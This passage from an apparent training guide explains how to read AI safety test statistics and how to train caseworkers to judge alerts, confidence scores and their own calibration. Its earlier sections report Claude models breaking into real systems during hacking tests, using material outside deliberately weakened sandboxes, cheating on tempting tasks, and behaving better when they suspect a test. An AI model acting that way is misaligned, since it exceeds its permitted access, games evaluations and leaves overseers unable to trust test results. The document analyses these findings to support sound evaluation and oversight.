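The rule holds only if the trials are independent, come from real use and include a reliable way of noticing failures.

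As with a benchmark, repeating the same conversation does not add extra trials. If the supplier ran 30 conversations ten times each and the assistant behaved the same way on every run, the upper limit on the failure rate would be about 10% instead of 1%. Staged conversations may also be easier or harder than real ones.

If reviewers notice only half of all leaks, the 1% limit applies to the leaks they would notice, and the limit for all leaks is 2%. The food-ordering assistant's quality gate missed every defect in 100 conversations, so the rule of three would have given a falsely reassuring limit of 3%.

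Even a developer searching its own records can miss serious failures. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes how the company's Claude models broke into other organisations' systems during hacking tests. The models had been told they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected them. Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts and disclosed three incidents in July. In August, it found a fourth incident, from January, in a set of transcripts it had overlooked. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no others as severe.

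That scan found all four known incidents again. But four cases are too few to rule out that the scan misses half of all such incidents, since the exact formula gives an upper limit of 53% on the share missed. The four known cases may also have been easier to find than any that remain.

### Three doubts and what to do about each

A reader who distrusts a safety result should work out why, because the remedies differ.

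| Doubt | What would help |
| --- | --- |
| The result may be luck | More trials of the same kind |
| The trials may be unlike real use | Different trials, closer to the work the system will do |
| The system may behave differently when it suspects a test | Evidence from outside the tests, and limits on the damage the system can do |

A 2026 incident shows the difference between the first two. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, gave Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise on a simulated network. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organisations. That is 21%, with a Wilson interval of 11% to 35%. Another 400 runs would narrow the interval, but the rate would still be for a model with internet access on and cybersecurity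 safeguards off. A company that wants to use the model for office work with safeguards on needs trials under those conditions.

In *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence*, Emmerson, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026) gave 18 models 1,188 test items on dangerous behaviour. They reworded each request in several ways and placed it in a simulated work setting. When they scored each item by the model's worst response instead of its average, safety scores fell by 14 to 37 points out of 100.

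Part of that fall is automatic, because the lowest of several scores can't be higher than their average. A blind reviewer also judged that about one in six of the sampled rewrites no longer tested the same harm. The result is still a useful warning for a buyer whose supplier tried only one wording.

### A published result: the sandbox tests

A sandbox is an isolated environment that limits which files, tools and networks an AI agent can reach. In November 2026, Anthropic published the results of tests in which it weakened a sandbox on purpose and recorded how often its models used material from outside. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic's Siren Test Catches Claude Slipping Out of Its Sandbox*, puts the number of scenarios at more than 1,800. With 1,800 as the total, the standard formula for the margin of error gives these ranges:

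| Model | Used outside material | Approximate count | 95% range |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mythos 5.2 | 3.1% | 56 | 2.3–3.9% |
| Opus 5.5 | 3.3% | 59 | 2.5–4.1% |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 5.1% | 92 | 4.1–6.1% |
| Mythos 5 | 39% | 702 | 37–41% |

The gap between Mythos 5.2 and Opus 5.5 amounts to three or four scenarios, which is too small to justify choosing one over the other. Sonnet 5.5 did worse than Mythos 5.2 by 2 points, with a margin of error of 1.3, which looks like a real difference if the scenarios are independent. If they came in groups of five, and all the scenarios in a group always had the same outcome, the margin would be 2.9 points and the gap could be chance.

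The gap for Mythos 5, however, is 36 points. Even if the test contained only 26 independent scenarios, the margin of error would be roughly 20 points, so the newer models clearly behaved better in this test.

#### Why 3.1% is not a rate per use

Anthropic's testers chose situations in which a model could misbehave, and most real tasks are not like that. To get a rate per task, an operator would have to multiply the 3.1% by the share of real tasks that put the model in such a situation. A share of 1 in 10,000 would give about 3 cases per million tasks, and a share of 1 in 100 would give 310. The test doesn't measure this share, which plays the same role as the base rate does for an alert.

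The percentage also depends on what counts as a failure. Anthropic ran another sandbox test, called Siren. *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren* (O'Rahilly and Kaviani, 2026) describes it as giving models routine tasks with something helpful just outside the sandbox. According to Faisal, the test combined 26 weakened environments with pressures such as deadlines to make more than 1,700 scenarios. Mythos 5.2 and the Claude 5.5 models reached outside the sandbox in 21% to 32% of the scenarios. In only 0.6% to 1.6%, they used what they found in a way that no reasonable reading of the task allowed. Mythos 5 did so in 25.8%. A journalist could therefore report that recent Claude models leave their sandbox a third, 3% or 1% of the time, and cite a real measurement for each.

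The models' instructions greatly affected how often they reached outside the sandbox. Naming the type of sandbox and listing six rules about its limits made every model 68% to 96% less likely to do so. Deleting text that gave the model broad authority over its machine, or told it to search thoroughly, cut the rate by 23 to 26 percentage points in five of the six models. An office that writes its own instructions for an agent may therefore see a very different rate from the published one.

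When Anthropic also combined the six rules with a tool for reporting weaknesses and an automatic check on the agent's actions, misaligned use fell to zero in five of the six models. This is a very good result, but it doesn't show that the true rate is zero. If each model faced all 1,700 scenarios, the rule of three gives an upper limit on the true rate of 0.18%, or about 1,800 cases in a million similar scenarios.

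### When the system may recognise the test

The improvement from 39% to 3.1% may have come from training that made the newer models better behaved, or from the models becoming better at noticing tests. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) disagree about which explains the newer models' better behaviour after the hacking exercise. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases.

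A model can suspect it is being tested and still behave as usual, so what matters is how much the suspicion changes its behavior. In Anthropic's own audit, an AI judge used readings of Mythos 5.2's internal activity to score whether awareness of a test had shaped a substantive choice. It judged that this had happened in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that the company reported hardly anything about whether this made the model behave better or worse, or by how much.

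The blogger peralice (2026) tried to measure the effect directly in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*. Fable 5.2 has the same underlying model as Mythos 5.2 but stricter safeguards (Pogorelec, 2026, *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*). In a task built to tempt models into cheating, peralice added one line to the prompt saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour.

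| Model | Cheated without the line | Cheated with the line |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fable 5.1 | 57% | 53% |
| Fable 5.2 | 34% | 7% |

Fable 5.2 also cheated on a programming task that had exploitable flaws but was not designed as a trap. The work took a couple of days, the comparison used a single environment, and peralice calls the findings very tentative. Still, they suggest that the newest model may behave better in obvious traps than it ordinarily does.

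A margin of error can't account for a model that behaves differently when it recognises a test. Suppose a model recognises 90% of test scenarios and never misbehaves in those. If it misbehaves in 3.1% of all test scenarios, it must misbehave in 31% of the ones it doesn't recognise. If it recognises every test, a clean record over 300 or even 3 million trials is compatible with any failure rate in real use. The 90% is invented, and running more of the same tests can't measure the real figure.

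Trainees should therefore learn to ask for other evidence. A supplier can run the same task with and without signs that it is a test, as peralice did, and report the difference. It can also look for failures in records of real use. The office can limit the harm by giving the assistant access to only one applicant's file at a time, which works whether or not the assistant recognises tests.

### From a tiny rate to a yearly count

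The expected number of failures is the failure rate multiplied by the number of uses. The caseworker's office has 500 conversations a week, or 26,000 a year.

| Leak rate per conversation | The office (26,000 a year) | A national service (10 million a year) | A popular assistant (1 billion a year) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 in 100 | 260 | 100,000 | 10 million |
| 1 in 10,000 | 2 or 3 | 1,000 | 100,000 |
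| 1 in 1 million | 1 every 38 years | 10 | 1,000 |

The same rate can be tolerable for one office and alarming for the supplier or a regulator, who see the total across all offices. The office also learns little from a year without leaks. At a rate of 1 in 10,000, it would have no leaks in about 7% of years, even if nothing had been fixed.

Learners should check whether a failure rate is per action or per task. An agent might take 100 actions to finish a task. If 0.01% of its actions are harmful and the failures are independent, about 1% of its tasks include a harmful action. A supplier that reports the rate per action makes the agent look about 100 times safer than if it reported the rate per task.

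### Restating a result as counts

Counts help readers only if they know which group was counted, and with rare failures the choice of group can change the rate enormously. Anthropic's incidents come to one per 47,000 transcripts among the hacking tests it searched first (3 in 141,000), but one per 120 million across everything in its last scan (4 in 481 million). Both figures are correct. The first is closer to what a security firm needs, but neither is much use to a benefits office, whose staff don't give an assistant hacking tasks.

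Restating the sandbox result as "three in every 100 uses" would be false, even though it uses counts. A better version is: "In about 56 of 1,800 scenarios with a deliberately weakened sandbox, Mythos 5.2 used material from outside it. Nobody knows how often real tasks resemble these scenarios." The second sentence stops readers from multiplying 3.1% by their own number of tasks.

A good exercise is to have learners restate one result accurately in two ways, each using a different group, and then ask which group is closer to their own work.

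### When there is no settled reference class

These methods were designed for problems like the clinic's virus test. The clinic can count how often the test was right for thousands of earlier patients, and the next patient is similar enough to them for those counts to apply. A new AI model may have no comparable group of earlier cases. Earlier models were trained differently, and the new model's own test results may not apply to real use.

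Someone predicting Mythos 5.2's sandbox result could have guessed 39% based on Mythos 5, or 3% to 5% based on Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5. The second guess would have been right, but both comparisons were reasonable, and converting the percentages into counts would not have shown which was better. Philosophers call the difficulty of choosing a comparison group the reference class problem. Doctors face it too, since every patient belongs to many groups, but they can usually check which grouping predicts best.

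#### The case for giving a number anyway

An office that approves an assistant has made a numerical judgement, even if nobody has written it down. Suppose managers decide that one leak outweighs the benefit of 500 clean conversations. Approval then makes sense only if they believe the leak rate is below about 0.2%. After 300 clean trials, the rate could still be as high as 1%. Clean results from 1,500 realistic trials would come close to showing that it is below 0.2%. Writing down the 0.2% threshold shows managers what they are assuming and how much more testing they need.

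Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) claims that the company's models are "very unlikely" to have severe, widespread misalignment that nobody has detected. It supports this with four narrower claims, two that such misalignment is "unlikely" and two that it is "somewhat unlikely". Together these could justify "very unlikely", but readers can't check that without knowing roughly what numbers the words stand for and how much the four claims rely on the same evidence.

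Mowshowitz (2026) makes a similar complaint about thresholds in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*. He writes that Anthropic gathers a lot of data for its risk ratings and then decides by feel. In one biology test, for example, no plan scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and he asks what score would have changed the rating. He still agrees with most of the decisions.

The main objection to numbers is false precision. A judgement of "0.2%" looks just like a measured rate, and readers may treat it as one. If the event is a catastrophe that has never happened, there is also no record to check the estimate against. These are good reasons to give a range and label it as a judgement, but weaker reasons to use words alone, because "unlikely" is just as hard to check and means different things to different readers. Manheim's *Evaluating AI is Hard; Not Evaluating AI is Stupid* similarly argues that flawed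 test evidence is better than none if readers understand what the testers did.

#### Stating the quality of the evidence separately

Two reports might both put an assistant's leak rate at "probably below 1%", one after 300 realistic conversations and the other after an afternoon's discussion among experts. Readers can't tell from the range alone what evidence supports it. Medical guideline panels address this by using a system called GRADE to rate the certainty of the evidence as high, moderate, low or very low, separately from the size of a treatment's effect.

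AI risk ratings often combine how dangerous a model seems with how uncertain the evaluators are. In the system card (a published safety report) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic raised its rating of catastrophic risk from misalignment from "very low" to "low", explaining that the change reflected greater uncertainty after the hacking incidents. A reader who saw only the new rating could not have told whether the models seemed more dangerous or the company had become less sure of its evidence. These two cases call for different responses, because better tests can reduce uncertainty but don't make a dangerous model safe.

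Stating uncertainty about figures only slightly reduced people's trust in the figures and their source in experiments by van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues (2020), though organisations may fear a greater loss. Their paper, *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*, reports five experiments in which 5,780 people read figures on subjects such as unemployment and migration, with or without a statement of uncertainty. Participants noticed the uncertainty, but most of the fall in trust came from vague wording, such as saying that a figure could be somewhat higher or lower. Numerical ranges did little harm.

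Telling readers that the evidence is poor has a clearer effect. In *The effects of quality of evidence communication on perception of public health information about COVID-19*, Schneider, Freeman and colleagues (2021) showed 2,140 Americans a graphic about eye protection. People told that the evidence was low quality found it less trustworthy and thought eye protection less effective. People told nothing about its quality responded much like those told it was high. The effects were small, but they imply that readers may trust a safety report too much if it doesn't state the quality of its evidence.

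Neither experiment used AI safety results. The closest evidence is a survey by Emmerson and colleagues of 21 people who had explored the team's dashboard of safety scores. Twenty said they understood what a score meant, but only ten said they understood what it did not represent. The sample was small and the answers were self-reported, so real understanding may be lower. The dashboard linked each score to its sources and limitations, which suggests that the limits should appear beside the number rather than behind a link. For the caseworker's assistant, the entry could read: "Leak rate: probably below 1 in 100 conversations. Quality of evidence: low. The supplier staged all 300 conversations and did not check whether the assistant recognised them as tests."

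## Teaching by instruction, practice and feedback

Even a safety entry that plain helps only an operator who can interpret it. The caseworker needs a way to work out how many alerts are real, experience of how often her assistant is right at each score, and a fair idea of how often she is right herself. Researchers have taught these separately, and mostly to students or people recruited online rather than working operators.

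### Teaching a method for the sums

In 2001, the psychologists Peter Sedlmeier and Gerd Gigerenzer tested tutorials that took less than two hours. Some learners practised putting percentages into Bayes' rule. Others learned to turn the percentages into counts and arrange them in a grid or a tree. *Explaining success in Bayesian reasoning with the adaptive toolbox and expertise* gives their accuracy:

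| Taught | Before | Straight after | Five weeks later |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Formula | Near 0% | About 60% | About 20% |
| Counts | Near 0% | 75–90% | Still high |

Learners can remember the formula if they have a reason to. When the researchers offered a reward, people who had learned it stayed about 70% accurate, and some said in interviews that they had reviewed the method, something few operators will do unprompted.

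Ruscio and his colleagues saw a similar decline in *Comparing Bayes's Theorem to Frequency-Based Approaches to Teaching Bayesian Reasoning*. They taught 113 students either the formula or one of three methods based on counts. All the groups did equally well straight after the lesson, but four weeks later the formula group solved fewer problems.

The advantage of counts may depend on what learners already know. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Natural frequency tree- versus conditional probability formula-based training*, showed 231 South Korean medical students a 15-minute video about either a tree of counts or the formula. Both groups answered about 87% of questions correctly straight after the video. A month later they scored 72% and 68%, too close to show that either method worked better. Among students with no earlier lessons on the subject, though, the tree group scored 75% after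 a month and the formula group 59%. Most operators probably resemble these students. But the researchers made this comparison after the fact, and a quarter of the students had dropped out by then, so it needs repeating. The questions were also multiple-choice, and the students averaged 69% before any teaching.

#### Four courses compared

The German TrainBayes project tested which diagram to teach. In *How to teach Bayesian reasoning*, Steib, Büchter and colleagues assigned 515 law and medical students to one of four computer courses or to none. Each course took about half an hour and included a worked example and an exercise with individual feedback. All the test problems gave percentages without a picture, which is how an operator usually receives a supplier's figures. Some were about AI and other software, such as a face recognition system used to find banned football fans.

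The most successful course taught the *double tree*. For the clinic's virus test, it starts as an ordinary tree, which splits 1,000 people into 10 infected and 990 uninfected, and then into groups of 8, 2, 95 and 895. Below these, the branches rejoin by test result, so the 8 and the 95 combine in a box of 103 flagged people. Learners can see both numbers they need, 8 and 103. People who read counts often divide by everyone tested instead of everyone flagged, and an ordinary tree has no box for the flagged total.

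The table gives the researchers' estimates for a student with average school grades in mathematics.

| Course | Before | Straight after | Eight weeks later |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Double tree with counts | 15% | 72% | 57% |
| Tree with probabilities, as taught in schools | 15% | 58% | 38% |
| Counts without a diagram | 15% | 56% | 34% |
| Unit square with counts | 15% | 54% | 33% |
| No course | 15% | 26% | 25% |

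Counts alone did no better than the school method, which weakens the simple advice to teach counts instead of probabilities. Students did better when they learned counts with a suitable diagram, but after eight weeks a typical student who had learned the double tree still got more than four in ten problems wrong.

The students' notes help explain the results. Straight after the course, 79% of the double tree group drew the diagram, and eight weeks later 50% still did. For the unit square, the share fell from 58% to 22%. The unit square is also a poor choice for AI alerts, because the area for a base rate of 1 in 1,000 is too small to draw to scale. Students remembered the school tree best, and 78% could still draw it after eight weeks, but their scores had fallen by 20 points, which suggests that learners can remember a diagram without knowing how to use it.

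Students with better mathematics grades generally learned more. But in the test straight after the course, weaker students taught with the double tree had gained about as much as stronger ones. This is a good reason to choose the double tree for staff with mixed mathematical ability.

#### From easy problems to harder ones

An operator who has learned to interpret one alert may later face two alerts in a row, or a detector that can also return "unclear". Hoffrage and colleagues gave 78 people one page of instructions for the basic breast cancer problem, then tested them on problems of these two harder types.

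| Instructions | Format of the harder problems | "Unclear" result possible | Two tests in a row |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| How to use the formula | Percentages | 18% | 22% |
| How to turn percentages into counts | Percentages | 40% | 40% |
| How to use counts in a tree | Counts | 73% | 81% |

In an earlier experiment without instructions, people solved 1% and 6% of these problems when the problems gave percentages, and 59% and 38% when they gave counts. The one page of instructions therefore helped a good deal, and it helped most when the problems already gave counts.

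The participants kept the page beside them as they worked, so the results don't show that they had memorized the method. This hardly matters for an office, because keeping a blank double tree on a caseworker's desk is cheaper than a longer course, and she can work from it instead of from memory.

### Practice without an explanation

Some of the benefit of a course may come just from solving problems. Pighin, Ghin and Tentori (2026), in *Repeated exposure rivals lightweight training in Bayesian inference*, gave 256 people in the United Kingdom medical test problems that stated all the counts. Participants solved four problems, practised on six new ones the next day, then solved the original four again straight away and 8 to 10 days later. One group practised with plain text and no feedback. The other two groups learned after each practice problem whether they were right. One of these also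 saw the key words highlighted, and the other watched a 32-second animation of the groups in the problem.

| Practice | Before | Straight after | 8–10 days later |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plain text, no feedback | 39% | 67% | 63% |
| Highlighted text and feedback | 35% | 65% | 59% |
| Animation and feedback | 44% | 62% | 60% |

These are averages over two types of question, one about positive results and one about negative results. Neither the highlighting nor the animation gave a consistent advantage. People also improved on the type of question they had not practised, although those problems reused the same numbers in reverse.

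None of the groups received an explanation of the method, so the experiment doesn't show that explanations are useless. Participants were also given the counts every time. Students in the TrainBayes study who took no course had to start from percentages, and they gained only about 10 points from retaking the tests. Practice may be enough for operators whose screens show the counts, but those who receive percentages probably need to learn the conversion first. In either case, trainees should spend most of the lesson solving problems rather than watching slides.

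### Practice with feedback on one system

The caseworker can find out whether her assistant is right 90% of the time when it reports 90% confidence by checking a table of past results, if the office has one, or by learning from experience. She can't work it out from a formula. *Learning to Trust* tested how well people learn this from experience.

The study's 200 participants, recruited online, each completed 50 trials in about nine minutes. They watched moving coloured dots for one second, then saw an AI's answer about which colour had the most dots and its confidence, rounded to the nearest 10%. They judged whether the AI was right or wrong, got immediate feedback, and earned a cent for each correct judgement. Every colour had the same number of dots, so participants could succeed only by learning what the confidence scores meant.

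The AI was right half the time in all four groups, but its confidence scores differed.

| AI's confidence | Correct judgements, first 10 trials | Correct judgements, last 10 trials |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Standard | 62% | 86% |
| Too high | 55% | 87% |
| Too low | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed (high when wrong) | 42% | 69% |

People with the overconfident AI accepted 62% of its wrong answers at first and 19% by the end, when they also accepted 92% of its right answers. This is a better result than Li, Yang and colleagues got with a warning and ten practice photographs, which shifted people from relying on an overconfident AI too much to relying on it too little.

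The reversed scores were much harder to learn. In the group given these scores, 44% of people failed to learn, meaning they were right in no more than 60% of the last 20 trials. In each of the other groups, fewer than 15% failed.

#### Trust and sensitivity

The researchers explain the learning with two quantities. *Baseline trust*, b, is how much a person believes the AI whatever its score. *Sensitivity*, w, is how strongly the person's belief responds to the score. If c is the confidence on the screen and v is the person's own estimate of the chance that the AI is right, then

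log(v ÷ (1 − v)) = b + w × log(c ÷ (1 − c))

Someone with b = 0 and w = 1 takes every score at face value. A higher b raises belief at every score, and a higher w makes belief differ more between low and high scores. If w is zero, the person ignores the score.

At the start, the average participant had a b of 0.60 and a w of 0.69. After 50 trials with the overconfident AI, b had fallen to −1.9 and w had risen to about 2.8. The formula turns these values into beliefs:

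| Confidence on the screen | Belief at the start | Belief after 50 trials with the overconfident AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 65% | 13% |
| 70% | 77% | 62% |
| 90% | 89% | 99% |

People had learned to distrust the AI's middling scores and to trust its highest ones even more, which was correct for this AI.

The model also describes each step of the learning. After every trial, the person compares the outcome (1 if the AI was right, 0 if it was wrong) with the earlier belief, and adjusts both quantities:

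new b = b + learning rate × (outcome − v)

new w = w + learning rate × (outcome − v) × log(c ÷ (1 − c))

The learning rates differ between b and w, and between right and wrong answers. Suppose a new user of the overconfident AI sees a score of 90%, believes the AI has an 89% chance of being right, and then learns that it was wrong. At the average learning rates for that group, b falls from 0.60 to 0.19 and w from 0.69 to 0.59. The next time the user sees 90%, they believe the AI has an 82% chance of being right. If the AI had been right the first time, b would have risen by only 0.03, because the user already expected a right answer. People therefore learn most about how far to trust such an AI from its confident mistakes, and they learn slowly if they rarely see one.

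A trainer could use the same two quantities to diagnose a trainee's mistakes. A trainee who accepts too many answers at every score has too much baseline trust and needs to see how often the assistant is wrong overall. Another may accept answers scored 55% as readily as those scored 80%, and needs to compare how often the assistant is right at different scores.

In the reversed group, people who learned ended with a w of about −2.2, so they had learned to read the scale in reverse. The others ended with a w near zero, so they had stopped using the score rather than continuing to misread it. That would be sensible if the score were worthless, but they were ignoring useful information. An office that finds a reversed score should fix or remove it, since nearly half of its staff might never adapt.

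#### What made the learning easy

Four features of the experiment helped people learn, and most oversight work lacks at least one of them.

| In the experiment | In much oversight work | What a course can do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| People learned the truth at once | The outcome takes months or never arrives | Use past cases with known outcomes |
| The AI was wrong half the time | Errors may be 1 in 20 or rarer | Include more of the cases in which errors are common |
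| The AI never changed | Updates change the scores | Repeat the practice after an update |
| Scores separated right from wrong answers almost perfectly | Scores often separate them poorly | Measure discrimination before the course |

Fifty trials contained about 25 errors. An operator whose assistant is right 95% of the time would need about 500 cases to see as many.

The last row is easy to overlook. Based on the figures the researchers used to generate the experiment's scores, a right answer would outscore a wrong one more than 99% of the time, compared with 63% for the caseworker's assistant. People who found the right cut-off in the experiment could be correct in about 97% of trials. The caseworker couldn't reach that accuracy with any amount of practice, because her assistant's scores don't separate right answers from wrong ones well enough.

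The participants also had no opinion of their own to compare with the AI's. An operator who has one gains another source of evidence, but that opinion may also be wrong.

### Training people to judge their own certainty

An operator who thinks she is right 90% of the time, but is right only 70%, will often keep her own answer when she should take the AI's, even if she understands its scores perfectly.

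Researchers have tried since the 1970s to make people's confidence match their accuracy. In *Training for calibration*, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980) had people make 200 probability judgements in each of 11 sessions and gave them detailed feedback. People improved considerably, but almost all the improvement came after the first round of feedback. The improvement carried over modestly to several related tasks and not at all to two others. A second experiment with only three sessions had much the same results, so longer training seems to add little.

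The type of feedback matters more than the amount. Benson and Önkal, in *The effects of feedback and training on the performance of probability forecasters*, asked people for 55 forecasts in each of four sessions. Those who saw how their stated probabilities compared with their results became better calibrated, in one step rather than gradually. Finding out only what had happened made little difference. Finding out the truth was enough in *Learning to Trust*, but the task there was different. Someone learning about an AI's scores can watch what happens each time the screen shows 90%. To learn the same about her own 90%, she would have to remember dozens of her judgements and count how many were right, unless a trainer did the counting for her.

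Good calibration also doesn't ensure good discrimination. Stone and Opel (2000) compared feedback on people's own performance with feedback about the subject they were judging. Performance feedback reduced overconfidence without improving discrimination, while feedback about the subject improved discrimination but increased overconfidence. Similarly, teaching operators to spot the assistant's mistakes could make them overconfident in their ability to do so.

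Much of this training seems to work by making people less confident in general. Kelly and Mandel, in *The effect of calibration training on the calibration of intelligence analysts' judgments*, tested a commercial course on 70 analysts. Before the course, the analysts were overconfident when estimating unknown quantities, giving ranges that were too narrow, and the course reduced this problem. They were underconfident on questions with two possible answers, and the course made that worse. A trainer should therefore measure trainees' confidence on the actual task before telling them to lower it.

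A very short lesson can help people who are overconfident. *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (2025) reports that two minutes of training significantly improved assessments of uncertainty among about 2,000 national security officials.

#### Learning from an AI's caution

*Miscalibrated AI Improves Human Calibration* (2026) tested whether people can learn calibration by seeing an AI's probabilities. In the experiment, 300 novices recruited online judged the probability that images of white blood cells showed blasts, which are immature cells that indicate cancer when there are too many. After studying 40 examples, participants judged 100 images and saw the correct answer after each one. They then judged another 100 and saw an AI's prediction after each one instead of the correct answer. In both rounds, after every 50 images, they also saw what chance of a bonus their judgements would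 have earned. Finally, they judged images without any feedback.

The AI was right about 94% of the time, and the participants knew this. Each saw one of three displays. The first showed the AI's original probabilities, which were too cautious for such an accurate system. The second showed recalibrated probabilities, which were at most 10% or at least 90% for more than four in five images. The third showed only "blast" or "non-blast".

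| AI display during practice | Calibration error before | Calibration error afterwards, alone | Accuracy before and afterwards |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original, too cautious | 0.063 | 0.041 | 70%, 74% |
| Recalibrated | 0.062 | No clear change | 69%, 72% |
| Label only | 0.067 | No clear change | 67%, 70% |

The calibration error here is the calibration part of the Brier score, so zero is perfect. Only the people who had seen the cautious display improved. At the start, when they put the chance of a blast at 90%, the cell was a blast about two-thirds of the time. By the end, it was a blast a little over three-quarters of the time, so they were still overconfident, but less than before.

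The novices were right about 70% of the time, so the certainty of a system that is right 94% of the time was too high for them to copy. The cautious display showed certainty closer to what their own results justified. Novices who saw it seem to have copied its overall level of certainty without learning which cells deserved more, since their accuracy and discrimination improved no more than the other groups' did. If so, telling novices that they were overconfident might have worked equally well, but no group in the experiment was told this.

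The experiment does not show that offices should display miscalibrated scores. It measured how well people judged cells after the AI was removed, and nobody made a decision with the AI's help. While such an AI is available, a novice who is right 70% of the time should nearly always follow it, and a display that makes it look unsure could discourage that. In the experiment by Li, Yang and colleagues, an underconfident AI helped people much less than a well-calibrated one. The caution also helped only because these learners were overconfident, and an underconfident group might have become worse. The researchers who ran the cell experiment say that their result does not justify secretly misreporting a model's uncertainty, and that its calibrated probability should remain available.

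Operators have a simpler option. They can see the assistant's accurate scores at work, and learn about their own overconfidence from their own results.

### Lessons about what AI gets wrong

Many AI literacy courses explain in general terms that models make mistakes. The few experiments that measured how much people relied on AI after such lessons suggest that the lessons help only some people.

In a 2022 experiment, Chun-Wei Chiang and Ming Yin gave laypeople different machine learning tutorials before they made decisions with a model's help. Some tutorials were interactive, and some covered the particular model people were about to use. An interactive tutorial on that model helped people who were good at the task stop following the model when they could do better themselves. None of the tutorials changed how much people who were poor at the task relied on the model.

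The study of 249 people by He, Kuiper and Gadiraju included a tutorial that revealed mistakes in the AI's advice. The tutorial helped people who had overrated their own performance to judge themselves better and rely on the AI more appropriately. It may have done harm to people who had underrated themselves.

Both results favour examples from the system operators will use over a general talk about AI. They also suggest that trainees should answer cases alone first, so the trainer knows who overrates and who underrates themselves.

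### A half-day course

The following course takes four hours and suits a group of up to about 20. Nobody has tested it as a whole, and none of the evidence for its parts comes from operators in a benefits office.

| Minutes | Exercise | Basis |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 20 | Answer one question about each kind of number, before any teaching | Inference |
| 60 | Draw double trees for alerts | Evidence from students |
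| 30 | Say what each percentage is a percentage of, and how precise it is | Inference |
| 15 | Break | |
| 70 | Judge 60 past cases and learn the outcome after each | Evidence from an artificial task |
| 15 | Compare own confidence with own results | Evidence for better calibration, inference for better use of AI |
| 30 | Look for planted errors and choose what to do | Inference |

The opening questions let trainees discover their own mistakes, as Mike and Hazzan do with their students. The hour on alerts is based on the class in *Boosting for insight and/or boosting for agency*, which taught medical students to turn percentages into a tree of counts. That class began with a five-minute introduction and used real figures for tests the students were already studying. An office should likewise use its own detector's error rates. The double tree can replace the ordinary tree, given the TrainBayes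 results.

#### Sample questions

The first question below uses the figures from the face recognition problem that Steib and colleagues gave to law students. The others are new.

| Question | Answer | Likely mistake |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Of 10,000 football fans, 0.5% are banned. A camera flags 80% of banned fans and 1% of the others. How many flags are right? | 40 banned fans and about 100 others are flagged, so 40 of 140, or 29% | 80% |
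| Of 50 past answers marked 90%, 40 were right. What should you expect of the next one? | About an 80% chance of being right, give or take 11 points | 90% |
| Two assistants score 80% and 83% on the same 100 questions. Is the second better? | Nobody can tell from this. The margin of error on one score is about 8 points | Yes |
| A new assistant leaked nothing in 600 staged conversations. How many leaks could the office see in 26,000 a year? | Up to about 130, if real conversations are like the staged ones | None |
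| A calibrated score is 85%, and a wrong decision costs five times as much as a check that would catch it. Should you check? | No. A check is worthwhile when the chance of error is above 20%, and here it is 15% | Yes, because the answer might be wrong |

Trainees should write down the group they are counting before they calculate anything. For the football question, this means writing "140 flags" before dividing.

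#### Practice on past cases

The trainer needs 60 cases with carefully checked outcomes. For each case, the trainee writes an answer and a percentage for how sure she is. She then sees the assistant's answer and score, makes a final decision and learns the outcome. Sixty cases in 70 minutes is fast, so a trainer with complicated files should shorten each one to a page.

If the assistant is very accurate, a random sample of 60 cases will contain too few errors to learn from, but adding wrong answers makes the scores look less reliable than they are. Suppose the assistant is right 95% of the time and the trainer picks cases so that a third of its answers are wrong. Even if the scores are perfectly calibrated in real use, an answer marked 90% would be right only about half the time during practice, and trainees would learn to distrust the scores.

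A better method is to choose more cases with low scores, but pick at random among the cases with each score. For example, an assistant might give 800 of 1,000 answers a score of 99% and the rest a score of 79%, with both scores accurate. A random sample of 60 cases would contain about 3 errors. A sample of 15 cases picked at random from the high-score group and 45 from the low-score group would contain about 10, and both scores would still be accurate.

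The trainer should tell trainees that the set contains more difficult cases than usual. Otherwise, they could leave with the wrong idea of how often the assistant fails. Von Felten and colleagues similarly found that people's choices drifted towards whatever a skewed model kept suggesting.

Afterwards, each trainee compares her average confidence with her accuracy on the answers she gave before seeing the assistant's. If she was 85% sure on average and got 42 of 60 right (70%), she was overconfident by 15 points. The margin of error on 60 cases is about 12 points, so the trainer shouldn't make much of smaller gaps. The trainee can also see how often the assistant was right at each score. If her own accuracy was about 70% at every score, she should usually take the assistant's answer at scores where it was right 80% of the time and keep her own where it was right 55% of the time.

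#### Planted errors

A planted error is a wrong output that the trainer writes or alters on purpose. Planted errors belong in a separate exercise, after the practice with scores, because the assistant did not assign the scores attached to them. Trainees should know that the exercise contains planted errors, but not which outputs they are or how many there are.

The most useful practice examples are fluent, confident and wrong about something in the file. For instance, the assistant might explain in two paragraphs that an applicant qualifies because savings of 4,000 are below the limit of 10,000, with a score of 80%. But the bank statements show a second account with 9,000 in it, so the total is 13,000 and the applicant doesn't qualify. A trainee can't find this error by rereading the explanation and has to check the statements.

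The practice set should include as many correct answers as wrong ones, and some of the correct answers should have low scores. Otherwise trainees can do well by rejecting everything, and they may do the same at work. For each case, trainees choose whether to accept the answer, check it or escalate it, and say what they would check first.

#### Refreshers

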